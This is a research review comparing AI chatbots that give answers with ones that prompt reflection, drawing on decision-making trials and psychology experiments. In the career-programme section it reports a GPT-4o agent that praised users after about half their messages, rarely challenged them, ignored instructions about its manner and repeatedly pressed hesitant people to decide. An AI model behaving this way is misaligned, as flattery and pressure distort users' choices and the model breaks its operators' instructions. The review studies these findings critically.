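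BIT's testing of Pip suggests an explanation. When there were two offers, Pip sometimes treated the expensive one as an anchor and steered people towards the cheap one, which BIT considers a misuse of the idea. When there were three, it correctly identified the print-only offer as a decoy that pushes people towards the full package, but then recommended the full package as the most logical choice. So two people who wanted the same thing from a magazine could get opposite advice depending on whether they saw the print-only offer, which neither should have wanted.

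BIT's test shows that Pip's advice depended on something irrelevant and that people followed it. It doesn't show that the people who switched chose the wrong subscription, because neither is correct for everyone. The drop with the reflective agent was smaller, at about 17 points, and not significantly larger than the drop without AI. The best argument for withholding advice in BIT's data is that an assistant that holds back its view can't pass on its mistakes.

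Pip's error is not rare. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 language models on 220 decision scenarios and found answers consistent with a known bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, depending on the model and the bias. So p in the formula above is sometimes low on the questions where people most want help.

### The trolley result and carry-over

Reflection had one clear advantage. Without AI, approval of switching the train was 71 points higher than approval of pushing the man. The reflective agent significantly reduced this difference, to 56 points. With AI answers it was 67 points, not significantly different from the result without AI. BIT suggests that the agent's questions made people consider how similar the two cases are, and so judge them more consistently.

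The estimates make that explanation doubtful. Approval of the switch barely changed, while approval of the push rose from 14% to 27%. The regression also seems to use each person's answer to whichever case came first. If so, people judging the push hadn't yet read about the switch and couldn't compare the two. Perhaps the questions drew their attention to the five lives or made them distrust their horror at the push, but we can't tell from BIT's experiment.

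BIT found no detectable carry-over after the chatbots were removed. The groups did not differ significantly on either the gym or the cinema choice. Some people had just read that money already spent on a hotel shouldn't matter, but they were still swayed by a cinema ticket they had already bought.

That is unsurprising for answers, since people had learned what to do about a hotel but not necessarily why. It matters more for reflective agents, because supporters often defend the extra effort as practice in thinking. But a few minutes of chat is very little practice, and the gym question was a weak test because the original decoy had not led people without AI to choose the more expensive package.

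### How far the results reach

Participants in BIT's experiment faced no real consequences for their choices, and BIT treats stated choices as a likely upper limit on real behaviour. With nothing at stake, a person may copy Pip's answer or ignore a reflective question just to finish quickly, so it is hard to know which arm gains more from the lack of stakes.

The study tested textbook biases, which a model may recognise from its training data. According to a seminar report from the University of Warwick's Gillmore Centre, models that recognise a bias test are less likely to imitate the usual human mistake. Ordinary decisions seldom look like a well-known experiment, so Pip was probably right more often in the study than it would be outside it.

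Pip also had the full scenario, including the free library room and the lateness figures for both routes. In ordinary use, the AI has only what the user types. If someone asks how to get the most out of a hotel booking without mentioning the library, the AI will give advice about the hotel. A question such as "what are the alternatives?" could prompt the user to mention the library. BIT's design removed that potential benefit of asking, because both chatbots already had information about every alternative.

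A forecasting experiment meets some of these objections. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six forecasting questions about future events, so no model could have memorised the answers. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and all of them had a chatbot. One group's chatbot had instructions based on the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in one's own reasoning. Another's had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often events of that kind usually happen. The third group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

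Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the weaker model. Excluding one question with extreme results, the gains were 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the biased one. Surprisingly, the biased assistant helped even though it was designed to give poor forecasts. Its users may have drawn on its knowledge and discounted its numbers, which would mean that people can benefit from flawed advice.

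The experiment does not show that answering helps more than asking. The comparison group had a weaker model and no forecasts, so either difference could explain the gains. The weaker chatbot also did not prompt people to reflect. The result supports giving people a capable model to consult when money is at stake, which is a broader claim than the one BIT tested.

### Comments on the user's own plan

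Pip either gave an answer or asked questions. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried something in between with 21 people, most of whom had investing experience. They built a portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old who would hold it for about ten years, choosing from 31 exchange-traded funds, which bundle many companies' shares and trade like a single share. They first chose alone, then revised the portfolio twice as simulated years passed, using a different assistant each time.

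One assistant, RecommendAI, listed funds to buy or sell at the press of a button. The other, ExtendAI, made people write out their plan and reasons, then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold. Its instructions were to point out blind spots without recommending particular funds, though it occasionally named one. One participant who meant to buy a single biotechnology fund learned from ExtendAI that two he was considering had different focuses, so he could diversify by holding both. ExtendAI therefore gave people information about their plan, which a reflection prompt alone would not do.

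The portfolios gained an average of 3.0 countries with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI. Participants also spread their money more evenly across countries with ExtendAI, but slightly more evenly across industries with RecommendAI. The gains in countries had a standard deviation of about four to six, so an average difference of 0.7 among 21 people is no evidence that either assistant was better. Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory, and their conclusion that ExtendAI led to better decisions is stronger than these figures support. Participants took about 17 minutes with ExtendAI and 9 with RecommendAI.

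The clearer difference was in how people felt about their decisions. With RecommendAI, 86% were confident in their choices, but only 43% were satisfied after seeing how the portfolio performed. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67%. The drop with RecommendAI may mean that its recommendations made people overconfident. It may also reflect disappointment with short-term price changes that the researchers had invented and neither assistant tried to predict.

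Preferences split almost evenly, with 11 people favouring RecommendAI and 10 ExtendAI. People who already had a firm plan got little from ExtendAI's comments, and one admitted looking for "sentences confirming my strategy". Those who were still undecided found the comments more useful. An assistant that comments on people's reasons therefore has to do so after they have formed some, but before they have settled on a plan.

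### ChatGPT against training in reasoning

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial comparing help from an AI with help with thinking. The participants were 1,053 first-year students in 13 classes at Bocconi University in Milan. In about 45 minutes, each student wrote a recommendation of up to 180 words on how the university could get more former students to notice and buy its merchandise.

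The study randomly assigned classes to receive access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training was a 12-question game with lessons and feedback on how to set out a chain of cause and effect, explain why each step works and say when a claim would fail. The other classes played a version without the lessons or feedback. Before writing, the trained students also saw a very short reflection prompt, which reminded them to use the skills they had learned.

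Twenty master's students, who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT, rated the recommendations from 1 to 5 for how well they would raise awareness and use of the merchandise. Each recommendation had three raters. The average scores were:

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 2.24 | 3.07 |
| With training | 2.14 | 3.04 |

ChatGPT raised scores by about 0.83, roughly one standard deviation, and made the recommendations more like those of three experts. It also gave students more ideas, but did not make those ideas more different from other students'. Training did not raise scores, but it made students much more likely to explain why an idea should work and when it might fail. It also made their ideas more varied, both within each recommendation and compared with those of other students.

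The raters seem to have marked students down for doing what the training taught. Among otherwise similar recommendations, those that included conditions under which an idea would fail scored lower, as did those that differed most from what other students wrote. The scoring guide gave top marks for listing many specific tactics, such as referral schemes, gift shipping and subscription boxes, and a language model produces such lists easily. Raters also agreed much less about recommendations written without ChatGPT, so the scores are a poor measure of those recommendations.

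OpenAI has an interest in this result because it makes ChatGPT. It also collaborated on the trial, and four of the paper's twelve authors worked for it as employees or as a contractor. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents the findings as evidence that ChatGPT and critical thinking are complementary. Asirvatham's *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025), the trial's public registration, lists complementarity as its first hypothesis, meaning that the two together would do more than the sum of their separate effects. On the scores, the combination added only 0.07 beyond that sum, which could easily be chance. It did exceed the sum on some measures of reasoning in the text. Mostly, though, the two were complementary only in the sense that each helped with something different.

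In the analysis that adjusts for students' backgrounds, training lowered scores by 0.11, a statistically significant difference. Asirvatham and colleagues nevertheless also write, in the abstract of a discussion-paper version, that neither treatment harmed any outcome. The harm from training is uncertain because the trial assigned 13 whole classes, while the analysis treats about 50 smaller groups of students as independent, which probably makes the margins of error too narrow. This problem matters much less for the effect of ChatGPT because that effect is so large.

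The choice of task may have favoured ChatGPT more than anything in the analysis did. In an article for Bocconi, *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Renda calls the assignment "particularly well suited to an LLM". Asirvatham and colleagues themselves cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which combining people with AI brought gains mainly in creating content and losses in making decisions. Writing a marketing recommendation is closer to creating content than to making a decision. The study's registration also included ratings of novelty, feasibility and financial impact, which the paper's main results leave out. Ratings of novelty would have been the fairest test of what the training achieved.

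### When no answer is correct

The argument for answering depends on one option being better and the AI being able to identify it. BIT's hotel, taxi and births scenarios all have such an option. A decision about having a child does not, at least not one that an AI could work out from a description, so the user doesn't miss out on a correct answer if the AI withholds a recommendation.

Defenders of answers can reply that hard personal choices include many easier questions. Someone thinking of moving abroad needs to know the visa rules, the likely rent and whether their qualifications will count. A reflective agent that responds to each of these questions with another question doesn't help. An assistant could answer all of them and still leave the choice to the user. This argument supports giving people facts, but not recommendations, though facts may be most of what people need from an AI.

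In the magazine scenario, whether the full package is worth $125 depends on whether the person likes reading on paper. Pip's instructions didn't include that information, but the AI recommended an offer anyway. If it had first asked "do you want the print edition?", the answer would have given it a reason to prefer one offer, and the third offer would have mattered less. Such a question isn't a reflection prompt, since its purpose is to tell the AI something the person already knows. But some people will discover only when asked that they don't know whether they want the print edition.

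## The view that more thinking is not the same as a better choice

Someone who doesn't know whether they want the print edition will still give reasons when a chatbot asks. They might say that paper is easier on the eyes, or that the magazines would pile up. These are sensible reasons, but they may only be the first ones that came to mind, and a person who has written them down may go on to choose by them. Several psychologists think reflection often goes wrong in this way. If they are right, a reflection prompt can make someone's reasoning longer and more varied while leaving the choice no better, or making it worse. On this view, the harm comes from the thinking itself, not from withholding a good answer.

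### Strawberry jam and psychology courses

The best-known evidence comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), which compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam agreed less with the experts than students who did no analysis.

In the second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. According to *Thinking Too Much*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they read detailed information about nine psychology courses, and the experts were students who had already taken them. One group only read the information, another wrote down reasons for and against taking a course, and a third rated whether each piece of information made them more or less likely to enrol. Wilson and Schooler report that both kinds of thinking led to choices further from expert opinion.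 According to AcaWiki, the effect was stronger in the group that rated everything, and the preferences of the group that wrote reasons did not differ significantly from those of the group that only read. The popular lesson that explaining a preference makes it worse is therefore based more on the jam experiment than on this one.

Wilson and Schooler propose that giving reasons can lead people to choose by the wrong criteria, such as features that are easy to put into words. They propose that rating every attribute has a different effect: it can make judgements more moderate, so that the options look more alike.

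A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a student's liking for a course is a weighted sum of two scores out of 10, one for the quality of the teaching and one for the convenience of the timetable. In this invented example, course A scores 9 for teaching and 3 for timetable, and course B scores 5 and 7.

| Weights (teaching, timetable) | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weights (0.8, 0.2) | 7.8 | 5.4 |
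| After giving reasons (0.3, 0.7) | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| After rating everything (0.5, 0.5) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A student would normally choose course A, which starts at nine but has a lecturer who makes people want to read. The early start is easier to write down as a reason than the lecturer's skill, so a student asked for reasons gives the timetable more weight and chooses course B. A student asked to rate everything weighs the features more evenly and ends up with a tie. Both students' judgments change even though they have learned nothing new about the courses.

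These two groups did roughly what reflective agents prompt people to do. Writing out reasons adds depth, and going through every attribute adds breadth. In the course experiment, going through every attribute did more harm than writing out reasons.

### Using people's own satisfaction as the standard

Both experiments judge choices by other people's opinions. A student who prefers a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake, and a course that most people enjoyed may not suit everyone. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raise this objection to the earlier work themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and they ran an experiment that used people's later satisfaction as the standard instead.

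Researchers showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other 21 wrote about their degree and career plans. After they had all rated the posters, the experimenter told them they could take one home and left the room while they chose. Of the 22 women who had given reasons, 14 took a painting, compared with 20 of the 21 who hadn't.

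About 25 days later, another experimenter, who didn't know which group each woman had been in, phoned 40 of them and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied than those who had not. Cohen's d for the difference was about 0.7, but with 20 women in each group the true figure could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.4. On the day they chose their posters, the women who gave reasons had liked them no less than the other group did.

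The women's written reasons may explain this. On average, they gave about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, even though women who gave no reasons much preferred the paintings. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about water lilies. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also closely matched her later ratings, with an average correlation of .93. Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons faded from memory over the following weeks and the women's usual tastes came back, so those who had chosen a humorous poster were left with one that no longer suited them.

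Women who gave reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than women who took one without giving reasons, averaging −0.10 against 0.23 on a standardised scale. This fits badly with the account that regret comes from having taken the wrong poster. Wilson and colleagues warn against reading much into such comparisons, because the groups depended on what the women chose and some were tiny. Still, the result leaves the finding that giving reasons lowered satisfaction better supported than the explanation for it.

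### When giving reasons does no harm

Wilson and colleagues do not recommend giving up reflection. They expect it to cause trouble only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with what a person already feels. That is unlikely with something like a can opener, because the plausible reasons for liking one are probably the real ones. They also point out that some first reactions, such as racial prejudice, are worth changing. The same applies to the urge to keep the hotel room in BIT's experiment. Thinking should help when the first reaction is worse than the reasons that would replace it.

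Knowledge probably matters too. Among women who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.6 out of 9 on average, against 7.4 for those who didn't. Among women with more art courses, the figures were 6.5 and 6.3. The evidence that the two groups differed was only marginal, but an earlier experiment on political attitudes had found the same pattern. This is a concern for reflective agents, because people usually turn to them for decisions they have never made, such as whether to have a first child.

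Asking people to reflect more may not solve the problem. In another study by Wilson's group, people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Asking people to concentrate on what they feel, without trying to explain it, may work better, since people who do this do not show the same disruption.

*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which people who deliberated about their preferences became less consistent in them. In a study of how justifying a judgement changes it, the psychologist Sieck describes research showing that explaining can help by giving more weight to the aspects of a situation that matter, but can hurt performance on other tasks. These mixed results fit the weighting model above, in which the value of reflection depends on the weights it produces.

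The jam experiment seems to have no published direct replication. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, of New York University, restage it in a teaching video, which illustrates the effect but does not test it. In *Registered replication report* (2014), Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and 87 co-authors worked on a replication of a related finding of Schooler's, that describing something in words can harm people's memory of it. Memory and liking are too different for that study to substitute for a replication of the jam experiment.

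### Scoring a reflection

Researchers who build reflective agents have so far mostly measured people's reasoning, most explicitly with PROBE. Tarvirdians and colleagues adapted it from Ullmann's model for judging reflection in education, which was itself built from 24 earlier models. Ullmann's model assesses whether a person has learned something from an experience, which makes little sense before a decision, so PROBE instead records which kinds of thought a person has, how often, and whether each comes with a reason or supporting detail. It sorts thoughts into seven aspects: belief, awareness of difficulties, experience, feeling, intention, insight (using past experience in the present decision) and alternative perspective (seeing the matter as someone else would).

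Here is how a coder might score a short, invented reflection by someone thinking of moving abroad:

| Thought | Aspect | Elaborated? |
|---|---|---|
| Living abroad makes people more independent. | Belief | No |
| Getting a visa will be hard, because my degree doesn't count there. | Awareness of difficulties | Yes |
| A friend of mine moved to Lisbon two years ago. | Experience | No |
| I feel sad when I think about leaving my parents. | Feeling | No |
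| The weather isn't very important. | Belief | No |

The coder first splits the text into thoughts, then assigns each one an aspect, then checks whether it is elaborated. This person's breadth is four of the seven aspects, and their depth is 20% because they elaborated one thought in five. The missing aspects are intention, insight and alternative perspective.

Suppose a chatbot asks how other people see the move, and the person adds that their partner would rather stay because of a recent promotion. The partner's preference could change the decision, and adding it raises breadth to five aspects and depth to two thoughts in six, or 33%. The scores would rise by the same amount if the person instead wrote that a neighbour is against the move because the food abroad once made her ill. PROBE counts every aspect equally, as Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge, and cannot mark a thought as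 irrelevant.

Three coders scored reflections by 40 people, each on one of four big decisions, such as whether to have children, and agreed well on the scores. People used an average of 3.2 of the seven aspects of reflection, and nobody used all seven. Beliefs were the most common kind of thought, and alternative perspectives and insights were the rarest. One person elaborated on every thought, but all of them were beliefs, while another covered many aspects but elaborated very little.

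People mostly rated their own reflections above their PROBE scores, especially for depth. Several who gave themselves full marks said they had thought about their feelings, so they may have been rating how much the exercise moved them. Paid online participants also have a reason to present their work favourably. Comparing a rating out of five with PROBE's count of aspects is rough, and neither scale measures good judgement. Tarvirdians and colleagues say they do not want to judge whether a choice is good or bad.

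### An agent that decides when to broaden and when to deepen

Reflecti-Mate uses this kind of scoring during a conversation, with three categories of thought instead of seven. At each turn it either broadens or deepens the user's reflection, choosing partly by chance. To broaden, it takes a prepared question from the category that the user has neglected most. To deepen, it finds the category with the lowest average score per thought and asks about the least developed thought there. The user in the earlier example, whose totals were 5, 1 and 0, had three internal thoughts averaging about 1.7 (5 ÷ 3). The one external thought, about rent, scored 1, so the agent would deepen by asking about rent. It also becomes less likely to return to a thought if earlier questions about it got short answers.

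Tarvirdians and colleagues tested the agent with 128 people who were facing a big decision, such as buying a home or ending a relationship. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts alone. Half then talked to Reflecti-Mate. The other half talked to an agent with the same language model and goals but no running score of their thoughts. Conversations lasted at least ten turns.

Users' language was mostly analytical with the simpler agent. With Reflecti-Mate it was more evenly spread, with less analytical (d = −0.51) and more emotional (d = 0.35) and intuitive language (d = 0.24). Seventy-two per cent of Reflecti-Mate's users agreed that its questions had helped them combine head, heart and gut, compared with 44% of the simpler agent's users. Users rated the two agents about equally at helping them elaborate their thoughts.

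These results are weaker evidence of better reflection than they seem, because the agent's questions prompt the responses that the study measures. One of its prepared questions is "What emotions come up when you think about making this decision?", and anyone who answers it will use emotional words. The agent also asks about gut feelings and what the user's heart wants, so users can easily agree later that the questions involved heart and gut.

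Tarvirdians and colleagues also conclude that Reflecti-Mate preserved people's own ways of thinking, while the simpler agent pushed everyone towards analysis. But among users whose language was most intuitive at the start, intuitive language fell sharply with both agents, and if anything more with Reflecti-Mate (d = −1.86, against −1.60 with the simpler agent). Some of that fall would have happened without any agent, because people selected for an extreme score usually score closer to average the next time.

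The researchers did not ask participants for a decision at either stage, and they write that assessing outcomes would take longitudinal studies. The study also had no arm without an agent, so it can't show whether ten turns with either agent were better than another ten minutes of thinking alone.

### Asking users why

In the follow-up, Tarvirdians and colleagues studied whether the agent was right to broaden the discussion when it did. The 62 users were facing real decisions. At each pause, the agent told them what it had noticed, for example that they had mostly discussed feelings, and asked for their reasons and what they wanted to explore next. It did not reveal its own plan.

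The 232 answers fell into nine groups. People mentioned deliberate focus, a habit of avoiding certain feelings, the demands of the decision itself ("Out of necessity, to pay bills") and the way their mind works, while some had no idea. One set of 19 moments looked nearly the same to the agent, so it would have treated them alike, but users' answers about them fell into eight of the nine groups.

Users chose the direction the agent had planned 45% of the time. With three categories and an option to stop, random picking would have matched the plan in about a quarter of cases, so the agent did better than chance but was still wrong more often than not. Tarvirdians and colleagues put more weight on another figure: when people carried on, about 74% of their choices led away from the category they had discussed most. If all three categories were on offer, random picking would have given 67%, because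 two of the three led away from that category, so the figure may not reflect a strong appetite for breadth.

If Wilson and Schooler are right, asking people to explain their focus may also lead them to produce a plausible reason and then steer the rest of the conversation by it. Tarvirdians and colleagues accept that these explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations. They also say their study doesn't show whether acting on users' reasons improves anything, and that nobody can establish the quality of a big life decision within one session.

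### Feeling sure and being right

One recent experiment did check what people gained from the extra thinking, although it measured learning, not decisions. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 participants, mostly students, to four versions of a chatbot. The first was a standard version. The second answered questions and then asked users to explain the answer in their own words. The third challenged users with counterarguments and common misconceptions. The fourth gave hints step by step and released a full solution only after users had tried.

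Participants spent six to eight minutes learning about an academic concept and ten to fifteen on a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task they rated how well they understood it and then answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

People who used the standard chatbot felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. People who had to explain answers back reported a heavier workload, and their confidence came closest to what they knew. People who were given hints learned the most, without a matching rise in frustration.

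This supports people who want chatbots to make users work, and it counts against any claim that extra thinking is generally wasted. But effort is a poor guide to results, since the version that demanded more work did not teach the most. The hints also did more than make people think, because they gave information a piece at a time. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite earlier work in which questions alone made people more engaged but taught them nothing extra.

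Each version had only about 21 users, and the test came only a few minutes after the lesson, which is early to measure learning. The coin puzzle also has a correct solution, while someone deciding whether to leave a marriage may have no correct answer to compare their confidence against.

### Awareness as the goal

For decisions like that, supporters of reflective agents can say that the agents are meant to help people understand their own thinking, not to produce a better choice. The PROBE study aims to show people which kinds of thought are shaping their decision and which they have left out. Someone who notices that they have considered only the money can then decide whether money is what matters. This helps them whichever way they choose, and may make it easier to explain the decision to a partner or to live with the result.

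I think this is a good reply to anyone who wants to score life decisions against expert judgments. It is a weaker reply to Wilson and Schooler, who argue that the reasons people become aware of may not be the ones that moved them. Wilson and Dunn's review *Self-Knowledge* lists attitudes among the parts of the mind that are largely inaccessible to consciousness. A person could finish a long conversation with a clear but wrong account of their motives and feel more self-aware than before.

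Part of the reply still holds despite this objection. People can notice that they haven't thought about a partner's wishes, or that the thought of moving makes them sad, without a theory of their own motives. The risk comes mostly from explaining the sadness, so an agent that asks "what do you feel about this?" may be safer than one that asks "why do you feel that?". Reflecti-Mate asks both kinds of question, and the study did not compare them.

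### A trial that would settle it

A trial to settle the question would follow one kind of real decision until people could judge how it went. Job offers would suit such a trial because they have a deadline, and a year later the person has either stayed in the job or left.

Researchers would recruit people who have a job offer they haven't answered, and record which way they are leaning. They would then randomly assign each person to one of four arms: no help, written questions, an agent that asks for reasons, or an agent that asks only what people feel and what they have left out. Coders who don't know who was in which arm would score each reflection with PROBE. After six months and after a year, an interviewer who also doesn't know the arms would ask whether the person is still in the job they chose, is looking for another, and would choose the same again. The questions about behaviour matter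 because people tend to talk themselves into liking what they have chosen. Luck would affect individual results, but it should average out across the arms if the groups are large.

The trial would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, it would need about 390 people to finish in each arm. The career trial, in which people who used an agent ended up more doubtful than those who used a form, lost about a third of its agent users within a month. At that dropout rate, the new trial would have to start with about 600 people in each arm, or 2,400 in all.

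## Whether an AI conversation does more than a written list of questions

The proposed job-offer trial includes an arm with written questions because a form may be all that people need. If a form with the same questions works as well as an agent, the benefit comes from reflecting, and the AI adds only expense. Supporters of agents expect a conversation to help more because an agent, unlike a form, can ask for more when an answer is thin or bring up something the person said the day before.

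Four research teams have used random assignment to test whether an AI conversation does more than a written list of questions. Serena Soh of Stanford and colleagues ran the career trial, whose conversations Nepal and colleagues later analysed. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) compared an AI career coach with a questionnaire. Li and colleagues had people reflect on a policy, with or without a chatbot, before discussing it in a group. *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) compared a chatbot with reflective writing on a political question.

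| Trial | People | Outcome | Agent compared with writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career reflection (larger study) | 224 completed | Commitment to a career plan, and doubt about it | Slightly less commitment (β = −.07), slightly more doubt (β = .04) |
| Career coaching | 323 analysed | Self-rated progress on goals after two weeks | No significant difference (d = 0.08) |
| Group deliberation | 1,173 in 391 groups | Quality of the discussion | Better (d = 0.27) |
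| Political views | About 5,000 in two experiments, one with a writing arm | Moderation of extreme views | More moderation |

Nobody can sensibly average these results, because feeling sure of a career plan and arguing well about facial recognition are different things.

### A career programme in two formats

Soh and colleagues ran their programme first with 165 students and then with 277 people recruited online, 224 of whom finished. On the first day of activities, participants chose a career goal. They then picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps with dates, and on the last day imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. The form asked open-ended questions and ended each day with a short written summary. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, covered the same topics in the same order.

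Daily surveys showed that the programme worked in both formats. But by the end of the larger study, people who used the AI agent had explored their commitments in less depth than those who used the form (β = −.08), identified with them less (−.07) and had a weaker sense of purpose in life (−.08). They were also more flexible about their careers (.06), and a month later they were exploring a wider range of careers (.13).

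These differences are small. At the end of the programme, none had a Cohen's d above about 0.16. The differences between the formats were statistically significant only in the larger study.

The extra doubt may not have harmed anyone, since some of the plans may have been poor. Participants in the larger study were about 25 on average and had to choose a goal on the first day of the programme. One wrote that it would have been useful to think about other jobs too. Wider exploration a month later could also reflect a sensible decision to keep their options open.

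However, well-founded caution should come from examining a plan more closely, and agent users reported exploring theirs in less depth. The programme also improved their mood less from day to day. On balance, the doubt looks more like mild unease than insight. Settling the question would require a later outcome, such as whether people were happy with the careers they entered, but the trial followed them for only one month.

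### What the agent did with its instructions

To find out why the agent did slightly worse, Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 messages that users and the agent exchanged. Two people coded a sample of 200, and language models whose coding matched theirs labelled the rest. The categories for the agent's messages included praising the user, giving advice, challenging a plan and pressing for a decision.

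The trial team rewrote the agent's instructions between the two studies, so Nepal and colleagues could compare the changes in the instructions with the changes in the agent's behaviour.

| Share of the agent's messages | Student study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| At most two sentences long | 24% (told to be concise) | 72% (told to write one or two sentences) |
| Gave advice | 20% (told to offer suggestions) | 8% (advice not mentioned) |
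| Praised or reassured | 84% (told not to overdo it) | 52% (told not to validate everything) |
| Challenged the user | 1.1% (not told to) | 1.2% (told to be gently challenging) |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that anyone could check by counting, and ignored rules about its manner. The length of its messages and its near-total failure to challenge fit this conclusion well. Its praise fits less well, since it fell by 32 points when the wording became firmer, although the change of participants may explain some of the drop. The agent also broke rules that were easy to check by counting. In the student study, its instructions allowed one question at a time, but about 40% of its messages needed several answers.

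A challenge, in this coding, means raising a doubt that the user hasn't raised, such as asking how someone would adapt if their posts online got little attention. More than half of the participants in the larger study never received one in four days. Challenge was also the code on which the two human coders agreed least. Nepal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

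κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was .34 for challenge, partly because challenges were rare. Suppose two coders each mark 2 messages in 100 as challenging, and only one message is on both lists. They agree about 98 messages, but they would agree about 96 by chance, so κ is only about 0.5. Because the coders' agreement was low, the true rate could be somewhat higher than 1.2%, but challenges would still be rare if it were several times higher.

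The agent praised participants after about half of their messages, whether they were weighing options, describing a bad day or typing a few words. Excluding brief openers such as "Great", about a third of the agent's messages contained praise. One participant wrote that the study had "just reaffirmed things I already knew".

The data don't support flattery as an explanation for the trial's result. The agent praised some people in a quarter of its messages and others in nearly three-quarters, and those it praised most did no worse than those it praised less. Everyone received some praise, so the trial can't show how people would have done without any.

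The agent's lack of challenges matters more to whether a conversation does more than a form. Prompts to consider the opposite have some of the best evidence behind them, and an agent that almost never offers an opposing thought can't do much that a form doesn't. The career trial fairly tested the agent that people received, but it didn't test one that asks what might be wrong with a plan. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer models may follow instructions about how to converse better, but a designer would have to read the transcripts to know.

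### Pressure to decide

Nepal and colleagues think the extra doubt most likely arose because the agent could ask for a decision again, while the form asked for each one only once.

In one conversation, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better for finding a better-paid job. The participant said both. The agent agreed that this made sense, then asked which the participant would realistically try first. The participant chose seeking advice, without much conviction.

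In the larger study, the agent asked for a decision about ten times per person, and in nearly half of these requests it also praised an option. About 15% of the 1,145 replies to these requests didn't contain a decision. The agent almost always asked again, and just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment. But people worded these commitments less firmly than any others, averaging 3.8 on a five-point scale of certainty, compared with about 4.3 for the rest.

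People who received more requests to decide ended the programme with more doubt (β = .25), after adjusting for age, gender and initial doubt. This was the only one of Nepal and colleagues' 32 tests of this kind that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The association held after adjusting for how much people wrote and how long they spent, but β fell to .13 when the planning day, which had the most requests, was left out. In the student study, β was .10, which could be due to chance.

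The agent asked again when people hesitated, so hesitant people received more requests. Adjusting for doubt at the start doesn't fully correct for this. Someone might begin the programme sure of becoming a nurse, lose interest on the second day, and then get more requests because of a doubt the agent didn't cause. The weak commitments after a second request could also have come from people who were unsure anyway. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge this and call the pressure only a possible cause.

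Two other results suggest that pressure isn't the full explanation. Before looking at the end-of-study survey data, Nepal and colleagues predicted that people who had received more requests would have more career options still open and feel more torn by other people's advice. Neither prediction held. People who received more requests were also, if anything, slightly more committed to their plans, whereas agent users as a whole were less committed than form users. So pressure may explain the doubt but not the weaker commitment.

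Even so, Nepal and colleagues' advice to designers would be easy to follow. An agent should ask for a decision only once, accept "both" or "I'm not sure" as an answer, and not praise an option while asking someone to choose. A program can check a message against these rules before sending it, which is harder to do with an instruction such as "be gentle."

### Feeling answerable to a chatbot

An agent that waits for an answer may pressure people, but it may also help them follow through on their plans. Schimpf and colleagues tested this with 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and the US, who set three career goals for the coming month. One group only typed in their goals. Another first answered five written prompts about their background, priorities and what energised them. The third discussed similar topics with Leon, an AI coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

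About two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. People with the coach reported significantly more progress than those with no support (d = 0.33), but not significantly more than those with the questionnaire (d = 0.08). The questionnaire's advantage over no support was about three-quarters as large as the coach's, but it could be due to chance (d = 0.24).

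This doesn't show that the coach and the questionnaire work equally well. With about 110 people in each arm, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 in the questionnaire's favour to 0.35 in the coach's. People also had to spend 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 gave up on it, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

The clearer difference is in accountability, meaning how far people felt they would have to answer for their goals. It was higher with the coach than with the questionnaire (d = 0.43). People who felt more accountable also reported more progress, so Schimpf and colleagues calculated how much of the coach's effect might run through accountability:

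indirect effect = rise in accountability × extra progress per point of accountability = 0.51 × 0.29 ≈ 0.15

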